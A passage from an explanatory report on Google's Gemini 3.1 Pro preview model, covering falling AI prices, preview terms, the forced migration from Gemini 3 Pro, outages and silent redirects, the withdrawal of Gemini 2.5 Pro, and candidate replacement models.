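Google charged the same for 3.1 Pro in December as in February. By list price, it had become only slightly expensive compared with other models. In November, Artificial Analysis listed its $2 input price as the median for models in its price range, and its $12 output price as above the $10 median. However, the amount of ability that the same money could buy had changed.

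*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. It estimates that the cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for $0.30 a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

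At a price decline of 47% a quarter, something that cost $0.96 on 19 February would cost about 13 cents by early December. This is only a rough guide to the cost of 3.1 Pro's ARC-AGI-2 result, because the rate varied from 39% a quarter for some game-based puzzles to more than 50% for maths. Even at 39%, the price would fall to about 20 cents.

Roodman and Bye also found that the cost of a newly reached score fell fastest at first, by 66% a quarter, compared with 32% two years later. They suggested that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. A model that leads the rankings at launch, as 3.1 Pro did on Artificial Analysis's index, is therefore likely to lose its price advantage within months unless its developer cuts the price.

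Benchmarks can exaggerate the savings, as Roodman and Bye acknowledged. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used a different method, combining more than 21,000 price observations with benchmark scores. After adjusting for quality, Zhu found that prices fell by about half in a year, much more slowly than Epoch AI had estimated. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Zhu's estimate also varied with the choice of benchmarks.

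Epoch AI's figure applies to a buyer who needs a fixed level of performance and always switches to the cheapest model that reaches it. Zhu's per-task figure better fits buyers whose newer models reason at greater length. A developer leaving 3.1 Pro in December could end up in either position. The 100,000-token job would cost about 10 cents less with Hydrogen and 28 cents more with Carbon.

Developers who stayed with the same model saved very little. Zhu found that individual models' prices fell by only about 10% a year. Google did not cut 3.1 Pro's price at all.

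## What did preview status mean for people who relied on it?

Preview status let developers use Gemini 3.1 Pro in finished products, but with few guarantees. Google promised at least two weeks' notice before withdrawing a preview, then gave only 11 days when it shut down Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026. Developers who had to move to 3.1 Pro reported frequent errors and long waits. That summer, a team whose results had become less consistent asked whether Google had changed the model without changing its name, and had received no answer by 25 August.

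### Google's terms for previews

Google let developers on the Gemini API use preview models in live products. It warned that rate limits might be tighter and promised at least two weeks' notice before withdrawing a model. For most products it recommended stable models, which "usually don't change". It gave no similar assurance about previews, so developers could not assume that 3.1 Pro would stay the same.

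Google Cloud had stricter rules for Vertex AI. Its *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* generally limit previews to testing and forbid customers from showing the output to anyone else. By September 2026, Google had exempted 3.1 Pro on Vertex AI from both restrictions. The 2025 version of the terms had no exemptions, and it is unclear when Google added this one. A company that built 3.1 Pro into a product in February may therefore have broken the terms without realising it.

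The exemption did not bring a service guarantee. Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* excludes previews unless Google's documentation makes an exception, and Google mentioned none on the model's page as of 26 November. For models it covers, the agreement promises 99.5% uptime, which allows about 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. Google counts downtime when more than 5% of valid requests fail with server errors for at least five minutes. If it misses the target, customers can claim a credit of 10% to 50% of that month's bill. Companies that reserved capacity for 3.1 Pro had no guaranteed speed either, because that guarantee covered only three Gemini 2.5 models.

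Google Cloud also excludes previews from its Deprecation Policy, the contract terms for withdrawing a service. The table compares these conditions with those that Google Cloud's *Model versions* gives for stable models.

| | Preview on the Gemini API | 3.1 Pro on Vertex AI | Stable model on Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in production | Allowed | Allowed by September 2026 | Allowed |
| Notice before shutdown | At least two weeks | Not covered by the Deprecation Policy | Google announces a date once the next stable version is out |
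| Uptime guarantee | None in Google's definition of a preview | None found | 99.5% a month |

### How Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro

A week after releasing 3.1 Pro, Google announced that it would withdraw Gemini 3 Pro, the preview that 3.1 Pro replaced. These were the main dates in 2026:

- **26 February:** Google gave notice that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro.
- **6 March:** Google was due to point `gemini-pro-latest`, an alias for the newest Pro model, at 3.1 Pro.
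- **9 March:** Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro on the Gemini API and in AI Studio.
- **26 March:** Google Cloud's date for ending Gemini 3 Pro on Vertex AI.

Developers on the Gemini API had 11 days' notice. One of them, replying to Google's forum post *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, pointed out that two weeks would have run until 12 March and asked Google to wait until then. Google went ahead on 9 March.

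People who used the alias had even less time, with eight days between the notice and the planned switch. By July, Google was promising two weeks' notice by email for alias changes too, but it is unclear whether that rule applied in March. Google had last moved the alias on 21 January, so its users got a new model twice in about six weeks.

The three missing days could matter because switching models can take a lot of work. Google Cloud advises companies to get approval from their security, risk and compliance teams, then test the code, the quality of the answers and the system's behaviour under heavy traffic. Even a company that started on launch day had only 18 days to compare the two models side by side on the Gemini API.

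Google staff warned in the forum thread that requests for Gemini 3 Pro would return an error after 9 March. Instead, according to the release notes, Google redirected the old model ID to 3.1 Pro, so programs could keep running, but with a different model. This is convenient for a program that sorts emails but riskier for one that depends on a particular writing style, because no error message alerts the developer to the change. Programs that used Gemini 3 Pro to operate a computer may have stopped working properly, since Google doesn't list that feature for 3.1 Pro.

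Google had redirected previews before. In May 2025, it began sending requests for the March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the May version and told developers they didn't need to do anything, according to an announcement quoted in *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025). Some developers had expected the model to stay fixed because its ID contained a date. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, one complained that they had requested the March version and received a response labelled as the May one.

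Developers couldn't count on requests being redirected after a preview was retired, either. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, Vu_Thanh_Tung asked what would happen to another preview's ID after its retirement. The reply, in autumn 2026, was that requests would fail rather than redirect. In *Vertex AI generative models return 404 NOT_FOUND*, a developer described this kind of failure, when a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash suddenly returned a "not found" error after about two months of normal use.

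Vertex AI customers could use Gemini 3 Pro for 17 days longer than Gemini API users. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro* gives 26 March as the discontinuation date, four weeks after the notice on the Gemini API. Google gave about the same notice, 30 days, for several image and video previews in the Vertex AI release notes, *Generative AI on Vertex AI* (2026). But those notes have no entry for the end of Gemini 3 Pro, so a customer who relied on them would have missed it. A user in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan* reported a similar difference in 2025, when Vertex AI kept an old preview that Google had already redirected on the Gemini API.

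Some people moved to 3.1 Pro without choosing to because other companies' software switched them. In the code editor Zed, a change titled *Remove deprecated Gemini 3 Pro Preview* made users' saved settings for the old model select the new one, according to its release notes.

### Errors and long waits

Developers began complaining about 3.1 Pro's reliability soon after launch. Some reported severe problems, though individual posts can't establish an overall failure rate.

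In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview API requests failing/timing-out*, a developer reported about three successful responses in a week. Fewer than 10% of requests succeeded, so a program would need more than ten attempts on average to get one answer. Most requests ended after several minutes with error 503 (service unavailable), and Google attributed this to high demand in the error message.

Another developer in that thread had allowed six minutes per request, which was generous for Gemini 3 Pro, and was now trying ten. The developer thought 3.1 Pro's output was arguably better but doubted it could handle large datasets in production.

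The errors came at a bad time for people facing the March deadline. A developer in Google's highest usage tier had received nothing but 503 errors for days while Google was preparing to withdraw the model that worked. Someone later complained in the Google migration thread that Batch requests to 3.1 Pro never finished. Google staff asked one developer for details of the errors, but the reports continued into April and May.

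Not everyone had these problems at first. In *Gemini-3.1-pro-preview started failing on April 15, 2026 with 503/504* (2026), a developer described about two months of production use without them, almost the whole period since launch, before some requests began to hang for several minutes and fail. People are more likely to post when something breaks, so the forum probably makes the model look less reliable than it was for most users.

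Some failures were the developers' own mistakes. *Resolving Connection and Behavioral Issues When Migrating to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* traces common errors to people using a simple AI Studio key on Vertex AI, which requires a different way of signing in. The 503 errors, however, came from Google's servers.

A shortage of computing capacity is the most likely cause. *No capacity available for model gemini-3.1-pro-high on the server* (2026) quotes a 9 April error from Google's server that gave the reason as "MODEL_CAPACITY_EXHAUSTED". Moving Gemini 3 Pro's users to 3.1 Pro would have added to demand, although shutting down the older model presumably freed some capacity.

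Google's status page doesn't help much in checking the complaints, because several developers wrote that it showed no problem while their requests were failing. Outside measurements are scarce. APIYI's *gemini-3.1-pro-preview text/multimodal* (2026), a notice from a company that resells access to AI models, reported 503 errors from Google on 7 May. About 19 hours later, APIYI's *gemini-3.1-pro-preview recovered* (2026) reported that the model was working again, with waits of 15 to 54 seconds before an answer began. The notices confirm the outage, but the wait times come from two minutes of calls and don't show how fast the model usually was.

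Under the agreement for stable models, a half-day general outage would reduce monthly uptime to about 98.3% and entitle customers to a 25% credit. Customers using 3.1 Pro could not claim a credit, but they didn't pay for the requests that failed.

### Complaints about the writing

Several people in the migration thread preferred Gemini 3 Pro for fiction. They found 3.1 Pro drier and weaker at humour, and one considered it much worse in Japanese. Another had used both models on the same stories and thought it worked best to start a scene and set its tone with Gemini 3 Pro, then add detail with 3.1 Pro.

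These are personal judgements, and nobody in the thread reported a blind comparison. One user mentioned a worse result on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence, but gave no scores. The complaints are still plausible, because the improvements Google listed for 3.1 Pro were in software engineering, finance and spreadsheets, and a model can improve in those areas while getting worse at jokes.

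### Did Google change the model in July?

*Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?* (2026) describes a team that used the model to score audio recordings. The team sent 33 clips of about one second each in a single request, and the model returned a table with a category and a score from 0 to 100 for each clip. The team had kept the same settings since 15 April, but the results had recently become less consistent. It asked Google whether the model had changed between 6 July and 6 August, and whether there was a model name that would always refer to the same version.

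Google could have replaced the model, since it had never promised to keep the preview fixed. Users had correctly suspected such a change before. In *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a customer who noticed worse answers from a 2025 preview learned that Google had redirected it to the stable version. But that was a redirect from one model ID to another, and Google's release notes list no change to 3.1 Pro in July 2026.

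The notes do show that Google deprecated the temperature setting on 21 July. The team had set temperature to 0.0 to minimize variation, so if Google's servers stopped applying it, the scores would vary more even if the model stayed the same. This explanation fits the timing and the symptom, but Google announced only the deprecation, not that 3.1 Pro would ignore the setting.

There are other possible causes:

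- **Different recordings:** The team wrote that it had sent "the same kind of audio", not the same files. The newer clips may have been harder to score.
- **Ordinary variation:** Even at a temperature of 0, tiny rounding differences on the servers can change a model's answer. The team allowed up to 40,000 thinking tokens, which gave small differences plenty of room to grow.
- **New servers:** Google can change the systems that run a model without changing the model. Google Cloud's migration guide mentions "upgraded infrastructure" that counts tokens differently, although it doesn't link this to less consistent answers.

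The team could have checked for a redirect by looking at `modelVersion`, a field in the API's response that names the model. Developers used it to detect the redirect in 2025. But if Google had put a new version behind the same name, the field would presumably not have changed.

The temperature setting is the most promising explanation. To test it, the team would have needed to score the same clips repeatedly both before and after 21 July.

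### Were previews worth the trouble?

The best argument for previews is that developers could start using 3.1 Pro while it was still among the strongest models and cheap for its class. By the time Google had a stable model of similar ability, that advantage would have been smaller or gone. For a prototype, or a tool whose answers a person checks anyway, early access may be worth a few failed requests and a forced migration.

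Previews also let Google fix problems that users report, though it can do this without a preview stage. According to *Google releases updated Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a 2025 news article, users had criticised updates to that model for making it worse outside coding, and Google tried to correct this in the next preview. In July 2026, Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash partly to resolve complaints that 3.5 Flash, a stable model, produced too much text.

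The drawbacks are greatest when a program makes decisions that nobody checks, so a preview is a poor choice for that job. In *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a company asked when Google would withdraw the model. It explained that it used the model's output as a strict criterion for decisions, so even minor changes were a serious risk.

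Some developers had few alternatives, though. In *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro*, a team using the stable 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro models expected Google to deprecate them on 17 June 2026 and found that the newer models, including 3.1 Pro, were still previews. Google later kept the 2.5 models running for existing users, but new customers could not use them. *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users* shows Google's API rejecting a new project's request for 2.5 Pro. In May, Google released stable Flash models in the Gemini 3 series, but new customers who wanted a Pro model still had to use a preview.

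Stable models could also be short-lived. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash as a stable model on 13 August. Eight weeks later, it deprecated the model and began sending requests for it to 3.8 Flash. The release notes list no earlier warning.

### How developers could protect themselves

A fixed set of test inputs makes changes much easier to detect. The audio team, for example, could have scored the same 33 clips ten times in April and repeated the test every week. If the scores for a clip had ranged over two points in April and ten in August, the team could have ruled out harder recordings as the cause. A run that used all 40,000 thinking tokens would cost 48 cents at the Standard rate, so ten runs would cost about $5, or half that with Batch.

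Developers should also use an exact model ID instead of an alias such as `gemini-pro-latest`. That protects them from planned alias switches, but it would not have prevented the redirect in March. A program can catch some redirects by comparing `modelVersion` with the ID it requested and alerting the developer if they differ.

When a request fails with a 503 error, a program can retry with a longer pause each time, then switch to a backup model after a few attempts. A backup from another company is safer, because one developer on Google's forum found that Gemini 3 Flash was failing as well as 3.1 Pro.

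The second model needs testing in advance, even if it is a newer Gemini. Gemini 4 models reject requests that set a thinking budget in tokens, so the audio team's program would have failed if the team had changed only the model ID. The team would also have had to replace the budget with a thinking level.

Anyone relying on a preview model also needs to watch Google's deprecations page and their email for shutdown notices. Google gave 11 days' notice before shutting down Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who left for a two-week holiday on 26 February would have returned after the shutdown.

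## Did Gemini 3.1 Pro become generally available?

No, Gemini 3.1 Pro was still in preview in early December 2026, more than nine months after launch. Google had announced neither a stable version nor a shutdown date. In the meantime, it had made ten other general-purpose Gemini models generally available, first the cheaper Flash models and then the Gemini 4 series. It had also withdrawn its last stable Pro model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the Gemini API, and on 1 December it began redirecting requests for that model to a Flash model.

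### The model's status in early December

Google's deprecations page lists Gemini API models with their release and shutdown dates. As of 30 September, it listed 3.1 Pro as a preview with no shutdown date, according to *Gemini 4 Argon is for cyber defenders only* (Tuffin, 2026), an article on the developer site EveryDev.ai. Releasebot's copy of the API release notes has no entry about the model from 27 October to 3 December, so Google apparently neither made it generally available nor deprecated it in those weeks.

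Google Cloud was still adding services to the Gemini 3.1 Pro preview in November. On the 16th, it made its Deferred tier generally available for individual model requests. The tier halves the price of requests that can wait, with a target turnaround of 24 hours. All customers could use nine Gemini models on the tier, and `gemini-3.1-pro-preview` was the only one with "preview" in its ID.

That is weak evidence that Google planned to keep 3.1 Pro for a while, because Gemini 4 Argon was on the same list and Google deprecated it 15 days later.

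### What Google made generally available instead

The dates below come from the release notes of Google Cloud.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google's most cost-efficient Gemini model at the time |
| 19 May | Gemini 3.5 Flash | First stable Flash model since the 2.5 generation |
| 21 July | Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite | Both still available for production in November |
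| 13 August | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google released its successor, 3.8 Flash, 20 days later |
| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Recommended for new projects in September, along with 3.5 Flash-Lite |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Google deprecated it on 1 December |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google's most capable reasoning model |
| 12 November | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | For everyday coding and agents |
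| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | For complex coding and analysis |

Google did take other models of the same generation out of preview. Besides 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made two image models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Gemini 3 Pro Image, generally available on 28 May.

The closest parallel to 3.1 Pro is Gemini 3 Flash, which had been a preview since December 2025. Vu_Thanh_Tung asked on Google's forum about its future and was told it had no shutdown date yet. Google had gone straight to a stable 3.5 Flash and left the older preview running.

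Google seems to have planned the same for the Pro line. It presented Gemini 3.5 Pro at its developer conference on 19 May. Tech Times' *Google Gemini 3.5 Pro Nears June Launch With 2 Million Token Context* (2026) expected general availability in June, starting with Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers. The model did not come out in June, and when Google released three more Flash models on 21 July, iClarified's *Google Introduces Gemini 3.6 Flash, Flash-Lite, and Flash Cyber* (2026) noted that 3.5 Pro was still missing.

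Gemini 3.5 Pro did appear once in Google's documents. On 1 September, Google Cloud announced a new video-processing method for "Gemini 3.5 Pro and later models", although its notes never recorded a release of 3.5 Pro. Google's Gemini API documentation named only Flash and Flash-Lite models for the same feature, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to that documentation. The Google Cloud entry may have been left over from an abandoned launch plan. By the end of September, Axios had reported that 3.5 Pro never came out, as Tuffin noted.

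Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September but offered it only to cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program, so most developers who wanted a model stronger than Flash still had only 3.1 Pro. On 13 October, Google Cloud made Argon generally available, except for a special cybersecurity version that required approval.

Argon will also be short-lived. From 15 December, nine weeks after it became generally available, Google will send Gemini API requests for Argon to Carbon. Google says existing programs will keep working.

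### How Google withdrew Gemini 2.5 Pro

The long preview mattered most to companies that used Gemini 2.5 Pro in finished products. In December 2025, Google listed June 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for 2.5 Pro and recommended `gemini-3-pro` as the replacement. But Gemini 3 Pro was still a preview when Google shut it down in March. In February, mijoharas, a commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News, had already called it frustrating that Gemini 3 still had no "proper production endpoints".

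Google then changed the plan for 2.5 Pro several times, and the two services gave different dates. On the Gemini API, the main steps in 2026 were:

- **17 June:** The shutdown date that a team planning its migration cited in *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro*. Google did not shut the model down then.
- **3 August:** Google removed the shutdown date from its documentation, according to Tech Dev Notes.
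- **22 September:** Google limited the 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before. It described the models as still available and not deprecated.
- **2 November:** Google deprecated 2.5 Pro and removed it from the menu in AI Studio.
- **1 December:** Google began sending requests for 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 3.8 Flash prices.

Google Cloud moved the retirement date on Vertex AI to 16 October. Its lifecycle page said "Not before October 16, 2026", so this was the earliest possible date. In *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, however, someone running a production service on Vertex AI gave a fixed shutdown date of 17 October. Digital Matters' *Gemini Shutdown Dates This Fall* (2026) said on 29 September that the 2.5 models could end "as early as" 16 October.

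The two services also differed on other models. The post *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* reports that the Gemini API page listed no shutdown date for 2.5 Flash-Lite, while the Vertex AI page listed 20 October. The poster asked whether this was a documentation error or a real difference in policy. A real difference is plausible because Google Cloud has its own rules for retiring models. For example, it blocks new access to a stable model one month before the retirement date.

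It is unclear what happened to 2.5 Pro on Vertex AI after 16 October. Google Cloud's release notes list no retirement up to 23 November, but they also left out the end of Gemini 3 Pro. The announcement about sending requests to 3.8 Flash was for the Gemini API and may not apply to Vertex AI.

### What the switch to 3.8 Flash changed

Developers on the Gemini API had 29 days' notice of the December switch. A program that did nothing unusual would keep getting answers, but from a smaller type of model. Other programs could break, because 3.8 Flash handles some requests differently:

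- It checks thought signatures during function calling.
- It uses thinking levels instead of a thinking budget in tokens.
- It no longer supports sampling parameters, such as temperature.
- It no longer lets a developer write the beginning of the model's answer, a trick for forcing a particular format.

Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) argued that a silent switch is worse than a shutdown. Developers notice a shutdown on the first day because every request fails, but after a switch some requests fail while others return normal-looking answers from a model nobody has tested for the job.

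If the model ID is written into a phone app, changing it requires an app update, and people who don't install the update keep requesting 2.5 Pro. A company that calls the model from its own server can change the ID once for everyone.

The switch also has an advantage over a shutdown, which would have stopped every neglected program on 1 December, including simple ones that 3.8 Flash could handle well. A slightly different summary of customer emails is probably better than none, though an error message would be safer for a program that checks legal documents.

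In 2025, Google recommended a Pro model as the successor to 2.5 Pro, but a year later it sent requests for 2.5 Pro to Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro was a poor replacement because it was still in preview, and Argon cost much more than 2.5 Pro.

### The company with thousand-page documents

In mid-September, a developer called waldrews asked on Hacker News, "Did Google kill its enterprise workhorse model?", starting a discussion that Tuffin summarised. The developer's company processes millions of cases, each with hundreds of thousands of tokens of documents. A thousand-page document takes about 300,000 tokens. Waldrews thought OpenAI and Anthropic had nothing quite like Gemini for this work, even at more than ten times the price.

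The company needed a Pro model that usually got the reasoning right the first time, but Waldrews expected Google to withdraw 2.5 Pro in October. Waldrews complained that 3.1 Pro was "bizarrely still not in General Availability status", which meant the company couldn't use it for work restricted to the United States.

Tuffin couldn't find the October date on the Gemini API's deprecations page and suspected that it came from Vertex AI. Tuffin was almost certainly right, since Google Cloud's lifecycle page lists 16 October. Waldrews had treated the earliest possible date as a firm one, but a company with millions of cases can't wait until the last week to find out whether it will hold.

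General availability alone might not have solved the problem with US-restricted work, because Google offered 3.1 Pro only through its global endpoint. Google would also have had to add a US endpoint, which it provided for Neon and Hydrogen when it released them in November.

Other commenters mostly suggested ways around the problem:

- **Use Flash.** Ernsheong wrote that "Flash is the new Pro", and VirusNewbie considered 3.8 Flash at a high thinking level better than 3.1 Pro.
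- **Test and migrate.** Davedx was moving to the newer Flash models with careful testing. Some results had got worse, but the models worked well for the team's purposes.
- **Add checks.** One commenter suggested a system in which several AI agents verify the work.
- **Use open-weight models.** Torvin92 and kennywinker argued that a company can't control a model it reaches through an API. A company that runs a downloaded model can keep it for as long as it likes.

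Waldrews agreed that Flash wrote well and could handle long inputs, and that the newer Flash models beat the old Pro models on benchmarks. Waldrews's objection was about applying complicated rules to very large documents, where the company could tolerate few invented facts. Having several agents check the work seemed better suited to interactive software development than to high-volume work.

The price of long prompts strengthens that last point. At 3.1 Pro's Standard rate, the input for one 300,000-token document costs $1.20, so a million documents cost $1.2 million. Without caching, a second agent that reread every document would double the input cost.

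The replies didn't settle whether Flash was good enough for this job, because nobody reported testing it on similar documents. Davedx's experience is the most useful because it came from testing, but the team's work may have been easier. Waldrews didn't give error rates for Flash either.

It is also uncertain whether 3.1 Pro would have satisfied the company. In *Gemini 3.1 vs 2.5 Pro*, a developer who used Gemini for financial analysis found that the newer generation gave shallower reasons than 2.5 Pro for the same company analysis, and that it followed instructions and covered long documents less well. This is one user's experience, but the work was similar to waldrews'. In Google DeepMind's own tests, 3.1 Pro also got much worse at finding items as the context window filled up.

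When Google announced Argon two weeks after waldrews' question, a Hacker News commenter asked the company not to switch off its old stable Pro model before a new one was generally available. Google more or less met that request on the Gemini API, where Carbon became generally available on 10 November, three weeks before requests for 2.5 Pro started going to Flash. That left little time to test a new model on millions of long documents, and Carbon was more expensive.

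### Why did 3.1 Pro stay in preview?

At launch, Google said it wanted to validate the model and improve its agentic work, and it promised general availability "soon". Its release notes since then give no reason for the delay and no new date. Google's forum reply to Vu_Thanh_Tung advised companies to consider stable models for enterprise work, which did little to help those that needed a stable Pro model.

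Google most likely left 3.1 Pro in preview because it decided to focus on a successor. It presented 3.5 Pro only three months after launching 3.1 Pro, and there was little point in supporting a stable 3.1 Pro if a better model was due in June. When 3.5 Pro failed to appear, 3.1 Pro remained in preview. Gemini 4 then removed most of the remaining reason to make 3.1 Pro generally available. The history of Gemini 3 Flash fits this explanation, but Google has not confirmed it.

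Limited computing capacity may also have contributed to the delay. Developers got overload errors from 3.1 Pro in the spring, and Google might have owed Vertex AI customers credits for these errors if the model had been stable. This could explain a delay of a few months, but it is a less convincing explanation for the whole period because Google had the capacity to launch several larger models in the autumn.

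Ernsheong's comment suggests a third possibility, that Google no longer considered a Pro model necessary, but Google clearly still saw a need for larger models, even though it stopped calling them "Pro". Although it recommended Flash and Flash-Lite to new customers in September, it soon released Argon, Carbon and Neon, all more expensive than Flash and meant for harder work.

### What current users should watch for

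If Google makes 3.1 Pro generally available, it will probably release a new model ID without "-preview", as it did with 3.1 Flash-Lite. The preview ID would then work only for a limited time. On Vertex AI, Google retired the 3.1 Flash-Lite preview on 9 July, nine weeks after the stable version came out. It gave users of the two image previews seven weeks.

Google now seems more likely to shut down Gemini 3.1 Pro without releasing a stable version, since it has newer models to offer. The deprecations page is the first place to look for a shutdown date, which Google may announce less than two weeks in advance.

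Google could also redirect requests for 3.1 Pro to another model, as it did with Gemini 3 Pro. On 6 November, it deprecated a preview of an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for searching, and began redirecting requests to the stable version. That switch was harmless because the two versions were compatible and cost the same. Switching from 3.1 Pro to a Gemini 4 model could change the responses and the price.

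In July, Google clarified that its two-week email notice covers only alias changes that could break a program, according to Tech Dev Notes. People who use the alias `gemini-pro-latest` might therefore get no notice of a switch to a new model that accepts the same requests but writes differently.

### Which models could replace 3.1 Pro?

All four models below are generally available and have a context window of about one million tokens.

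| Model | Best suited to | What to check when moving from 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | Complex coding and analysis, including long documents | No explicit caching |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | The hardest tasks, when accuracy matters more than cost | Can use many thinking tokens |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Everyday coding, agents and quick analysis | No explicit caching; test difficult reasoning |
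| Gemini 3.8 Flash | High-volume work and fine-tuned models | Test difficult reasoning; the price rises in January |

Neon is the natural replacement for most people who chose 3.1 Pro for difficult work, and Google provides instructions for moving to it from Gemini 3 models. Neon can write much longer answers than 3.1 Pro by continuing them over several segments. Input and output share one limit of 1,048,576 tokens, so a 300,000-token document leaves about 748,000 tokens for thinking and the answer.

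The lack of explicit caching could be a drawback for a program that sends many questions about the same document. But Neon caches repeated material automatically, and Google says it keeps that material for longer by default. A developer should still check the usage figures before counting on the discount.

Gemini 3.8 Flash has two advantages unrelated to intelligence. Google Cloud can process its requests within Canada or Japan, which suits organisations that must keep data in either country. Customers can also fine-tune it, or train it further on their own examples. The owner of the fine-tuned 2.5 Pro service had asked whether Google would offer fine-tuning for 3.1 Pro. Up to 20 November, Google's fine-tuning announcements for the Gemini 3 series named only Flash and Flash-Lite models.

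Argon is a poor choice for a new project because its requests will go to Carbon from 15 December. The older 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite models were still available for production in early November, according to Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite*. They are better suited to simple tasks than to replacing a Pro model.

A company like waldrews' could choose a model by rerunning a few hundred finished cases on 3.8 Flash, Neon and Carbon, then counting the errors in each set. If Flash makes no more mistakes than the old model, the company can save a lot of money. If Flash makes more, the company can use the extra errors to estimate how much a more expensive model is worth.
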